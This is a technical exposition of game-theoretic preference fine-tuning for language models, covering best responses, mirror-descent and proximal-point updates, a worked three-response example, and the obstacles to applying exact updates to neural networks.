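# Approximate best responses and proximal steps in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

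## The preference game and its exact updates

Preference-based fine-tuning follows a language model's initial training on large bodies of text. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, people or an automated judge pick the one they prefer, and training makes responses of that kind more probable. In the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, then train the language model to write high-scoring responses. Newer methods do without the score and treat training as a game between two language models, each of which earns a payoff when its response is preferred. The theory of this game gives exact rules for improving a model, but nobody can apply them exactly to a neural network that produces text. The methods in use therefore approximate the rules, and they differ considerably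 in accuracy and stability.

### Policies, preferences and win rates

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities (see the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The resulting distribution over responses is the model's policy, π(y). The policy depends on the prompt, but the formulas omit the prompt because the updates below apply to each one separately. Fine-tuning usually starts from a model already trained on example answers, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

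A preference model, or oracle, gives the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a person, or a judge standing in for people, prefers response y to response y′. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one, so P(y ≻ y) is one half. The win rate of y against a policy μ is the average of P(y ≻ y′) over responses y′ drawn from μ. The win rate of a policy π against μ, written P(π ≻ μ), is the average of P(y ≻ y′) over y drawn from π and y′ drawn from μ.

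To measure how far one policy lies from another, the field uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

with the sum running over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and infinite when π gives some probability to a response that μ never produces. It is also lopsided: KL(π ‖ μ) and KL(μ ‖ π) generally differ. In fine-tuning it serves as a penalty on change.

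### Why a game

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which P(y ≻ y′) depends only on the score difference r(y) − r(y′) and exceeds one half exactly when r(y) > r(y′). Suppose people prefer b to a, c to b, and a to c more often than not. No scores can represent these preferences, because they would have to satisfy r(b) > r(a), r(c) > r(b) and r(a) > r(c) at once.

Such cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people who rank three answers differently. From best to worst, the first ranks them 3, 1, 2, the second 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, produce a cycle with two groups. One group, 60 per cent of the population, scores three responses at 1, 2 and 3, and the other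 40 per cent score them at 5, 3 and 1. Each group obeys Bradley–Terry, yet the mixture prefers the first response to the second and the second to the third with probability about 0.514, and the third to the first with probability about 0.536. These margins are small, and constructed examples like these don't show how common cycles are in real preference data. Psychologists have long disputed whether single individuals have cyclic preferences, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

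When preferences form a cycle, no single response is best, because each one loses to another. We can still look for the mixture of responses that is hardest to beat by setting up a game between two players. The first chooses a policy π and receives P(π ≻ μ), and the second chooses a policy μ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ μ). A Nash equilibrium policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, even when preferences are cyclic.

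In practice most methods play a regularised version, in which each player also pays for leaving the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(μ ‖ π_ref),

where τ (tau, which many papers write as beta) sets the strength of the pull. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it. The preference model is likely to be most accurate on responses like those the reference policy writes, and developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. They also prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. The price is that wins now count net of the penalties, so the regularised equilibrium can lose to some rival more than half the time on the raw comparisons.

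A small game makes all of this concrete. Liu and colleagues use one with three responses, a, b and c, and the preferences

P(b ≻ a) = 0.9, P(c ≻ b) = 0.9, P(a ≻ c) = 0.8.

The starting policy gives the three responses probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The cycle is much stronger than in the population examples above, which makes an algorithm's behaviour easier to see. The equilibrium is the mixture against which all three responses do equally well. Against a policy π, the win rate of a exceeds that of c by 0.3 − 1.1π(b), and the win rate of b exceeds that of c by 1.1π(a) − 0.4. Both differences are zero when π(b) = 3/11 and π(a) = 4/11, so the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), roughly (0.364, 0.273, 0.364). Every response, and hence every policy, wins exactly half its comparisons against it.

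### Best responses

A best response to a fixed opponent μ is a policy that does best against it. Without a penalty, the win rate of π is the average of the individual responses' win rates, weighted by π(y). An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so a best response puts all its probability on the response with the highest win rate, or divides it in any way among responses that tie for the highest. Against the starting policy, a wins 0.39 of its comparisons, b wins 0.46 and c wins 0.64 (for c, 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), so the best response is to write c every time.

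As a policy to keep, "always c" is worse than the one it beats. The standard measure of this is exploitability, the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half:

exploitability(π) = max over μ of P(μ ≻ π) − 1/2.

Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The starting policy has an exploitability of 0.14, because its best response, "always c", beats it 64 per cent of the time. Switching to "always c" raises the exploitability to 0.30, because a beats c 80 per cent of the time. Further best responses lead to "always a", then "always b", then back to "always c", and the exploitability never drops below 0.30. A best response can move away from the equilibrium even when the policy starts there, because all three responses tie against the equilibrium mixture, which makes "always c" one of the best responses to it.

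A penalty for leaving the reference policy softens the jump. The regularised best response maximises P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, which means that P(y ≻ μ) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) takes the same value for every y. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z.

The partition function Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. Z has three terms when there are three responses, but for a language model it has a term for every text the model could write. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy in ordinary RLHF, with the win rate against μ replacing the reward.

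When the starting policy is both reference and opponent, τ alone determines how far the policy moves. The win rates of c and b differ by 0.18, so at τ = 0.1 the update multiplies the odds of c over b by exp(1.8), about 6, and the new policy is (0.041, 0.207, 0.752). At τ = 0.01 the multiplier is exp(18), about 66 million, and the new policy puts almost all its probability on c. As τ goes to zero, the new policy approaches the unregularised best response.

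Even at τ = 0.1, the penalty does not make repeated best responses stable. If each new policy is the regularised best response to the previous one, with the reference held at the starting point, c gets 75 per cent of the probability in the first round, a gets 57 per cent in the second and b gets 57 per cent in the third. This happens because a best response is optimal against a fixed policy, but in self-play the opponent is the policy being trained, which has changed by the time the update is complete.

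*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines exploitability for the regularised game in the same way, except that the opponent's gain is net of both KL penalties. This exploitability equals τ KL(π ‖ ν), where ν is the regularised best response to π. At τ = 0.1, the starting policy scores 0.048 on this measure, compared with 0.14 on raw wins, because an opponent that exploits it incurs a KL penalty for moving towards c.

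### Mirror-descent steps

The natural remedy is to move part of the way and then measure the win rates afresh. A mirror-descent step does this by placing the penalty on distance from the current policy πₜ. It maximises η P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π ‖ πₜ), where η (eta) is the step size, and the same calculation as before gives

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)),

where ∝ means "equal up to division by the partition function". The update is explicit: everything on the right-hand side is known before the step begins. In the three-response game with η = 1, it multiplies the probability of a by exp(0.39), that of b by exp(0.46) and that of c by exp(0.64). The products are 0.295, 0.792 and 0.569, which sum to 1.656, and dividing by that sum gives about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). Response b still leads, though c has gained on it.

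In the regularised game the step also feels the pull of the reference policy, and the formula becomes

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)).

The first two factors form a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, which is a weighted average of their log-probabilities. When ητ = 1, the current policy drops out of the mixture and the update is the regularised best response to πₜ. The best response is therefore mirror descent with the largest sensible step size, and smaller values of η keep more of the current policy.

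The step size matters even for a single step. From the starting policy, the unregularised step with η = 1 lowers exploitability from 0.140 to 0.138, and η = 5 lowers it to 0.114. With η = 10 it is 0.143, now because the policy writes c so often that a has become the strong reply. An infinite step gives the policy "always c", which has an exploitability of 0.30.

Exploitability leaves out part of the story, however. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is 0.122 at the start and 0.127 after the step with η = 1, so the policy has become slightly harder to exploit and also moved slightly further from the equilibrium. This is no accident of the starting point. Writing out the definitions shows that a mirror-descent step changes the divergence by

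log Z − η P(equilibrium ≻ πₜ).

In this game the equilibrium ties with every policy, so the subtracted term is always η/2. Z is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)) over responses y drawn from πₜ, so by Jensen's inequality log Z is at least the average exponent, which is η/2 because a policy ties with itself. The change is therefore positive unless all three responses have equal win rates, which happens only at the equilibrium. For small η the drift per step is roughly proportional to η², so halving η halves the step but cuts the drift to about a quarter.

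### Proximal-point steps

A proximal-point step removes the drift by scoring the new policy against itself. Instead of responding to πₜ, both players enter a fresh game in which each pays an additional penalty of weight α (alpha) for leaving πₜ, and the next policy is the equilibrium of that game. At an equilibrium each player's policy is the best response to the other's, and here the two are the same, so the step must satisfy

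πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁)/α)

when there is no pull to the reference policy, and

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ/(τ+α)) πₜ(y)^(α/(τ+α)) exp(P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁)/(τ+α))

when there is. The new policy stands on both sides. The equation describes the answer without giving a way to compute it, and for this reason the step is called implicit. Tiapkin and colleagues call the method conceptual more than practical, because solving the auxiliary game exactly can be as hard as solving the original one.

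With three responses, we can substitute a guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with α = 1 and no pull to the reference, the guesses converge within a few rounds to about (0.185, 0.471, 0.344). The first substitution gives the mirror-descent policy with η = 1, so the two updates are close. The small difference between them changes the direction in which the policy moves, as the last column below shows.

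| Policy after one update | Probabilities of a, b, c | Exploitability | KL from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| Best response, no penalty | 0, 0, 1 | 0.300 | infinite |
| Regularised best response, τ = 0.1 | 0.041, 0.207, 0.752 | 0.143 | 0.603 |
| Mirror-descent step, η = 1 | 0.178, 0.478, 0.343 | 0.138 | 0.127 |
| Proximal-point step, α = 1 | 0.185, 0.471, 0.344 | 0.133 | 0.117 |

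Liu and colleagues prove that, in the game without a fixed reference, a proximal-point step brings the policy closer to the equilibrium by at least KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ) for any value of α. The new policy is a best response to itself in the auxiliary game. Since the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any policy, including the new one, the new policy can be a best response to itself only by moving towards the equilibrium. Reducing α makes the steps longer and less safe, and a small α leaves an auxiliary game almost as difficult as the original.

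### The last policy and the average policy

Convergence can mean two things in this literature. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if its final policy approaches the equilibrium, and average convergence if only the mixture of all the policies produced during training does.

Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, is the simplest example of the second kind. In every round, each player makes the best response to the uniform mixture of the opponent's past policies. On the three-response game, each round typically produces a policy that always gives the same response, and any such policy loses to some rival at least 80 per cent of the time. Yet the proportions of rounds spent on a, b and c approach the equilibrium values of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. With suitably small steps, the average policy of unregularised mirror descent also converges to the equilibrium, but its latest policy circles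 away from it.

For a three-entry table, the average policy is as good as the last one, but for a language model it takes much more memory. Sampling from it requires storing every network from the run and picking one at random for each response. Munos and colleagues cite this memory requirement as a reason to want last-iterate convergence. Averaging the networks' weights is a different operation without the same guarantee. In practice, developers deploy the final network or one good checkpoint, and they can infer little about it from a theorem about the average.

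One of two ways to guarantee convergence of the last policy with exact updates is to keep the pull towards the reference policy. Liu and colleagues show that regularised mirror descent then converges to the regularised equilibrium, and that each step multiplies the KL divergence by at most 1 − ητ/2, provided η is no larger than τ/(τ² + 1/2). At τ = 0.1, that caps η at about 0.2 and guarantees a reduction of only about one per cent per step. The regularised equilibrium also differs slightly from the equilibrium of the unregularised game. In the three-response game, with the starting policy as reference, it is about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), and a rival that always writes c beats it 52.9 per cent of the time.

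The other way is the proximal-point step. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a fixed reference, the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. Tiapkin and colleagues show that, with a fixed reference, each exact step divides the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + τ/(2α), so setting α equal to τ removes at least a third of the remaining divergence at every step. This is much faster than the rate for mirror descent, but each proximal-point step requires solving a whole game, and the step count doesn't include that work.

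## Why the exact updates cannot be computed for a language model

Each update in the three-response game works on a table that lists every response with its probability. For a language model, this table would be too large to write down, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^511 different responses of 100 tokens. The network instead stores a rule for choosing the next token, and this rule does not supply several things that the exact updates need.

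### The partition function

The partition function Z cancels when two responses are compared, so their multipliers in the mirror-descent step, exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)), are enough to determine how much the step favours one over the other. This helps with responses that already exist, but generating a new one requires a probability for each next token.

Suppose that in the three-response game a and b both begin with the token "Yes" and c begins with "No". The starting policy writes "Yes" with probability 0.7. After the step with η = 1 the probability should be 0.657, and finding this number takes the average multiplier over everything that can follow "Yes" (1.553) and everything that can follow "No" (1.896). In general,

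π′(next token | text so far) ∝ πₜ(next token | text so far) × V(text so far, next token),

where V is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)) over the completions that the current policy would write. The average for "Yes" has two terms here. For the first token of a 100-token response it has about 10^506.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls V a value function and shows that the true V gives an exact token-by-token sampler but is typically intractable to compute. Developers can train a network to estimate V, but small errors accumulate over a long text. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes random strings of the letters u, v and w, and the target is a random string without w. If the estimate of V is ten per cent too high whenever the last letter is u, the sampler writes u 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. Over 100 letters, this bias is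 hard to distinguish from ordinary random variation. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 238 extra u's, nearly five standard deviations. The paper's algorithm sometimes deletes tokens it has already written, which prevents this build-up for a broad class of errors.

Rejection sampling avoids V. It draws a complete response from the current policy, keeps it with probability exp(η(P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1)), and otherwise tries again. The result is exact, and one small step takes few drafts: the average is exp(η)/Z, which is at most exp(η/2), or 1.65 at η = 1. The partition function alone therefore does not rule out a single small step if the exact win rates are available. But unless training puts each step into the network's weights, the drafts must keep coming from the original model, and the bound on their average number grows to exp(ηt/2) after t steps. At η = 1, the bound is about 22,000 drafts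 per response after 20 steps.

Soft best-of-N sampling is an approximation that takes less computation. It draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to its multiplier. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) bounds the remaining KL error by log(1 + v/N), where v is the variance of the multiplier divided by the square of its mean. For the regularised best response at τ = 0.1 in the three-response game, v is 0.98, so the bound is 0.093 with ten responses and 0.010 with 100. Here v is small because c starts with a probability of 0.3. When the target gives high probability to responses that the current policy rarely produces, v can be enormous.

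A similar trade-off appears across machine learning. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that models that define probabilities only up to a normalising constant are flexible but hard to sample from and train, while models with a built-in constant can be sampled exactly but have restricted architectures. A language model has its constant built in because it normalises over the vocabulary at every token, but an exact update turns it into a distribution whose constant is unknown.

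The regularised step also involves a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. Mixing their next-token probabilities and renormalising at every token generally gives a different distribution over whole responses from the exact mixture. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm draws opponents from a mixture of this type. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because the existing implementation was too slow. They estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours, and identified sampling from the mixture as the main bottleneck.

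### The win rate of every response

Each multiplier depends on a win rate against the current policy, which in practice can be estimated only by sampling opponents from that policy and having the judge compare the response with them. If each comparison returns yes or no, the standard error after n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true win rate. With p near one half, a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 comparisons for one response to one prompt, and 0.01 takes 2,500. A preference model that returns probabilities needs fewer comparisons. For response c against the starting policy, a standard error of 0.05 takes about 92 yes/no labels or 32 probabilities.

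An error of 0.05 is large compared with the differences that drive the update. The win rates of a and b differ by 0.07 at the start, and estimates from 100 labels each would rank them in the wrong order about one time in six. The update then exponentiates the error. In a mirror-descent step with η = 1, an overestimate of 0.05 raises a response's numerator by 5 per cent. In a regularised best response, it multiplies the numerator by exp(0.05/τ), which is 1.65 at τ = 0.1 and 148 at τ = 0.01. Developers who weaken the pull to the reference policy by lowering τ therefore need much more accurate win rates.

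Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe this expectation as the main practical obstacle. They re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, a method that approximates the mirror-descent step, on a set of 63,967 prompts. Estimating win rates for five responses per prompt with 100 comparisons each would take 32 million judgements, and the exact method would need new estimates after every update because the opponent changes. They instead had a larger language model score all the candidates for a prompt in a single query, about 64,000 queries in total, and used the scores as a proxy for win rates.

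Checking whether a step has worked also takes many comparisons. In the three-response game, the step with η = 1 gives a policy that beats its predecessor 50.9 per cent of the time, and distinguishing this from an even result by two standard errors takes about 11,500 yes/no comparisons. AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark that Tsai and colleagues used, has 805 instructions, so one of their near-even results had a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

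### Shared weights

Even if the exact target policy were known, training would have to fit a network to it. Theorems usually assume realizability, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the target exactly. A network with ten billion weights cannot set 10^511 probabilities independently. It may still come close to the targets that matter, since good answers have much in common, but nobody can verify that it represents them exactly.

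Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a simple class of policies in which all responses share one vector of parameters θ:

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/τ).

Here φ(y) is a list of numerical features of the response, and ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is their weighted sum. The class includes language models in which training changes only the last layer. If the rewards are a weighted sum of the features, the optimal policy belongs to the class.

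A one-parameter version of the three-response game shows what happens when the model cannot represent the exact update. The features of a, b and c are 0, 1 and 2, so any change to θ changes the log-weight of c by twice as much as that of b. The regularised best response at τ = 0.1 requires log-weight increases of 0.7 for b and 2.5 for c, relative to a, and no value of θ gives both. The closest available policy, measured by the KL divergence from the target to it, is (0.020, 0.249, 0.731), while the target is (0.041, 0.207, 0.752). Response a gets about half its target probability, and further training cannot correct this.

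The weights also make the optimisation harder. The regularised payoff against a fixed opponent is concave in the probabilities, so an uphill path leads to the best policy, but it is not concave in the weights. If a single weight controls the probability p of one response through a softmax, the slope of p with respect to that weight is p(1 − p), which is about 2,000 times smaller at p = 0.0001 than at p = 0.3. When an excellent response is rare, a small change in the weight therefore barely changes the payoff. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that, without extra assumptions about the network, no one can guarantee that gradient training reaches the best policy.

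Responses affect one another even without shared features, because their probabilities must add to one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with ordinary rewards. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6, a second response 1/3, and divides the remaining half among worthless responses. Under exact gradient steps on a separate weight for each response, the expected reward rises steadily while the best response becomes exponentially rarer. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to both the response's current probability and its advantage over the average reward, so a common, fairly good response can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one as both take it from the worthless ones. An exact mirror-descent step would multiply the best response's probability by a larger factor than any other's. Even without noise, then,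 gradient steps on weights can lower a probability that the update they approximate would raise.

### A game inside each proximal-point step

Repeated substitution solved the auxiliary game for three responses. But each substitution is an exact update of the whole policy, so with a language model all the difficulties above would arise several times per step. Substitution also works well only when the penalty is strong.

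Complexity theory indicates how hard such games can be to solve. *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete* (Ianovski, 2014) considers two-player games in which each player chooses true or false for a set of variables and a logical formula decides who wins. A short formula can define a game with a huge number of strategies, much as a judge network of modest size defines preferences over every possible text. Deciding whether the game is worth at least a given amount to the first player is EXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and rules out any polynomial-time algorithm.

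The theorem does not apply directly to preference games, because their value is always one half. However, a standard construction turns any zero-sum game into a symmetric one. Each player chooses a strategy for both roles, and a coin toss then assigns the roles. An equilibrium of the symmetric game gives a solution to the original game, so finding equilibria of preference games is still hard in the worst case. Trained judges are probably much more regular than arbitrary formulas, but it is unclear how much easier this makes the game to solve.

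A good policy need not be complicated. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* shows that when each player has n strategies, an even mixture of roughly log(n)/ε² of them comes within ε of optimal play. With 10^511 possible responses and ε = 0.05, a few hundred thousand would be enough, but finding them is difficult. The paper places the search in the complexity class Σ₂, whose problems require a choice that works against every possible reply, and no efficient general method for solving them is known.

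Telling when the inner game has reached equilibrium is hard for the same reason, since it requires showing that no response beats the policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this difficulty in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* and end each inner game after a preset number of iterations.

### Why nobody serves the average policy

Unregularised mirror descent avoids the inner game, but only the average of its policies has a convergence guarantee. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of updates as roughly 1/δ² for a duality gap of δ, which is twice the exploitability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, δ = 0.05 requires 400 updates, and using the average policy means storing all 400 networks. An eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 400 of them take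 6.4 terabytes. The server would need to keep many of them in memory to answer quickly.

Averaging the weights into one network does not produce the average policy. In the three-response game, the average of the policies (0.600, 0.399, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.399, 0.600) is about (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), with an exploitability of 0.07. In a softmax table the weights are log-probabilities, up to a constant, so averaging them gives the geometric mean of the two policies, rescaled to sum to one. The first and third responses each have a probability near zero in one of the policies, which makes their geometric means small. The result is (0.055, 0.891, 0.055), with an exploitability of 0.34, because c beats b nine times in ten.

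The relation between averaged weights and the average policy is even looser in a deep network. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights then generally produces a network that computes a different function. Checkpoints from one training run usually lie closer together, and for small differences, averaging the weights roughly averages the log-probabilities, which again gives the geometric mean. Tiapkin and colleagues keep a moving average of weights in their practical method, but they use it as an anchor for training and do not claim that it represents the average policy.

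One could also train a new network on text sampled from all the checkpoints, but that network may add errors of its own. Tsai and colleagues note that none of their experiments evaluates the mixture covered by their method's theorem. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes earlier guarantees for the last policy to an added KL penalty towards the current policy. With that penalty, developers still have to compute a proximal step.

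### Which errors shrink with more compute

Sampling error arises because training uses only some of the possible prompts, responses and opponents. It falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The error is more persistent in self-play than in ordinary training because the best response changes whenever the policy does. Tiapkin and colleagues' proof for noisy gradients requires batch sizes that grow in proportion to the number of updates.

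Oracle error is the difference between the judge's answers and the preferences they are meant to represent. Part of it is noise, which more judgements reduce. For RLHF with a safety constraint, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the noise by a constant times √(log M/M) for M human evaluators, so going from 100 evaluators to 10,000 reduces the bound about sevenfold. Bias remains however many judgements are collected. For example, Tsai and colleagues always listed the response from a stronger teacher model last among the candidates, so any position bias in the judge affected that response every time.

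Optimisation error is the gap between the trained policy and the best one the network could represent. Longer training usually reduces it, but it may never reach zero because the problem is non-convex. Small errors in the inner steps can also produce a larger error in the final result. For the proximal-point method, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that an error ε in solving each inner game, measured by a squared gradient, adds at most 2ε/τ² to the final KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium. This bound is 200ε at τ = 0.1 and 20,000ε at τ = 0.01.

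Representation error would remain even after perfect training on unlimited data, as in the one-parameter example, but a larger network may reduce it.

Coverage error comes from good responses that training never samples. Five samples from the starting policy miss c 17 per cent of the time, and a response with a probability of one in a million takes about a million draws to appear once. More compute helps in principle, but the number of draws needed can be exponential. Foster and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that any algorithm in their sampling framework needs, in the worst case, at least about as many draws as the smaller of this ratio and exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 10^43 at τ = 0.01. A strong pull to the reference policy limits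 the search because the optimal policy then gives little probability to responses that are very rare under the reference policy, even good ones.

### Tabular guarantees and neural networks

The convergence theorems are correct for the algorithms they describe. Their conditions are easy to meet when there are only three possible responses, but mostly impossible to check for a language model.

| Source | Guarantee | Main conditions | With a neural network |
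|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Last policy of mirror descent reaches the regularised equilibrium | Exact win rates and exact updates | Estimates for a few sampled responses, followed by gradient steps |
| Tsai and colleagues, on Direct Nash Optimization | Average policy reaches an equilibrium | Realizable targets and data that cover them well | Neither condition has a guarantee, and developers deploy one checkpoint |
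| Tiapkin and colleagues | Last policy of the proximal-point method comes close to the regularised equilibrium | A small error in every inner game | Nobody can measure the error over all responses |
| Chen and colleagues | Last policy reaches an equilibrium of the original game | An equilibrium that uses every response | Implausible for unrestricted text |

The theorem in the last row covers optimistic multiplicative weights, a variant of mirror descent with two explicit steps per round. It assumes that the equilibrium gives every response positive probability, as it does for a, b and c in the three-response game. Every response with positive probability at an equilibrium wins exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, so for a language model a string of random tokens would have to do as well as a careful answer. The theorem also allows for an initial phase before fast convergence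 begins. The bound on the length of this phase grows at least with the square of the number of responses, and there are so many possible texts that the bound is uninformative for language.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes a finite set of policies in its analysis. This is fairly realistic, because computers store weights with finite precision. But an eight-billion-parameter network at 16 bits per weight has 2^(128 billion) possible settings. Statistical bounds of this type usually depend on the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 90 billion, far more than the number of preference comparisons in any fine-tuning run described here.

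## Taking gradient steps towards the best response

Taking a gradient step avoids most of the difficulties of solving for the best response to the current opponent. Developers estimate which small change to the network's weights would raise the regularised payoff, make that change, and then repeat the process against the updated opponent. Two sampled responses and one comparison are enough for a rough estimate, so developers don't need to compute a partition function or the win rate of every response.

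### One pair and one comparison

The method rests on REINFORCE, an estimator that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes a sampled response more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. In the version that Munos and colleagues use, the policy writes y, the opponent writes y′, and the weights move in the direction

∇ log π(y) × [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

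The first factor, which standard training software computes, is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step. Averaged over many samples, their product is the gradient of the regularised payoff against a fixed opponent. Subtracting 1/2 leaves this average unchanged because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. It also reduces the noise: in the three-response game, with one softmax weight per response and yes/no labels, it cuts the variance of the update to c's weight from 0.120 to 0.051.

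When both responses come from the current policy, one comparison can update both. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse this pairwise estimator,

(∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′)) × A, with A = p − 1/2 − τ h(y, y′).

Here p is 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 otherwise, and h(y, y′) is the log-ratio of the policy's probability of y to the reference policy's, minus the same log-ratio for y′. The advantage A is positive when y has won by more than its increased probability already reflects. Log-ratios have no upper limit, so the analysis clips A between −M and M.

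Suppose the starting policy is also the reference, so that h is zero, and it samples c and b. If the judge prefers c, A is 1/2. The weight of c rises by half the learning rate, the weight of b falls by the same amount, and the weight of a does not change. At a learning rate of 1, the average changes over all pairs and labels are −0.044 for a, −0.040 for b and +0.084 for c. These changes are exactly twice the payoff gradient, and halving the learning rate removes the factor of two.

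A single pair gives a poor estimate of this average, because the update to c's weight has a standard deviation of 0.31, nearly four times its mean. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean takes about 1,400 pairs, or about 2,900 with the one-sided estimator. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general condition under which such contrastive updates, which use both responses, have lower variance.

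Even without noise, the gradient points in a different direction from a mirror-descent step, because it also depends on each response's current probability. For example, response a has a clearly lower win rate than b, yet a gradient step lowers their weights by almost the same amount.

### The same update as a squared loss

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) looks like a different kind of method. It fits log-ratios to preference labels by least squares, originally on a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues' online version draws new pairs from the current policy at every step and minimises

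[h(y, y′) − (p − 1/2)/τ]²

with p equal to 0 or 1. (Tiapkin and colleagues print the target once as p/(2τ), which is equivalent if −1 rather than 0 stands for a loss.) Differentiating gives

−(2/τ) × A × (∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′)),

so a descent step on this loss is the pairwise REINFORCE step multiplied by 2/τ, apart from the clipping. The two agree on every sampled pair, as Tiapkin and colleagues note, and their convergence results therefore cover Online IPO as well.

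The equivalence depends on one detail of the implementation. The current policy generates the pairs, but the gradient ignores the effect of the weights on which pairs appear. Training therefore has no fixed loss surface to descend, and what matters is where the average update is zero. Calandriello and colleagues show that this happens only when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

which makes the policy its own regularised best response and hence the regularised equilibrium. The result identifies the resting point without showing that training reaches it.

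Other losses on the same pairs can have different stationary points. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the squared error with a logistic loss derived from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose b and c are the only responses, with P(c ≻ b) = 0.9. At τ = 1, the regularised equilibrium multiplies the reference odds of c over b by exp(0.4), about 1.5, whereas online DPO multiplies them by 9. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the two methods agree only when the preference is even.

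### Choosing the opponent

Self-play requires no extra network for the opponent, but the opponent changes with every update. Training against the fixed reference policy instead gives a stable target, but leads to a best response that other policies may exploit.

Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD lies between the two. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

π′(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − w) π_ref(y)^w,

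where w = 0 gives self-play and w = 1 gives the fixed reference. In the exact version, w equals ητ, and the new policy is a mirror-descent step from the mixture with win rates measured against the mixture. Ordinary regularised mirror descent starts from the same mixture but measures win rates against the current policy. With step sizes that shrink over time, Munos and colleagues prove that after T exact steps the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps.

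The neural version, Nash-MD-PG, replaces each exact step with one policy-gradient step. It also penalises distance from the reference policy instead of the mixture. For a single step, this changes only the strength of the penalty, because the gradient of the KL divergence to the mixture is w times the gradient of the KL divergence to the reference policy. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a more faithful version would freeze the opponent and take enough gradient steps to solve the inner problem.

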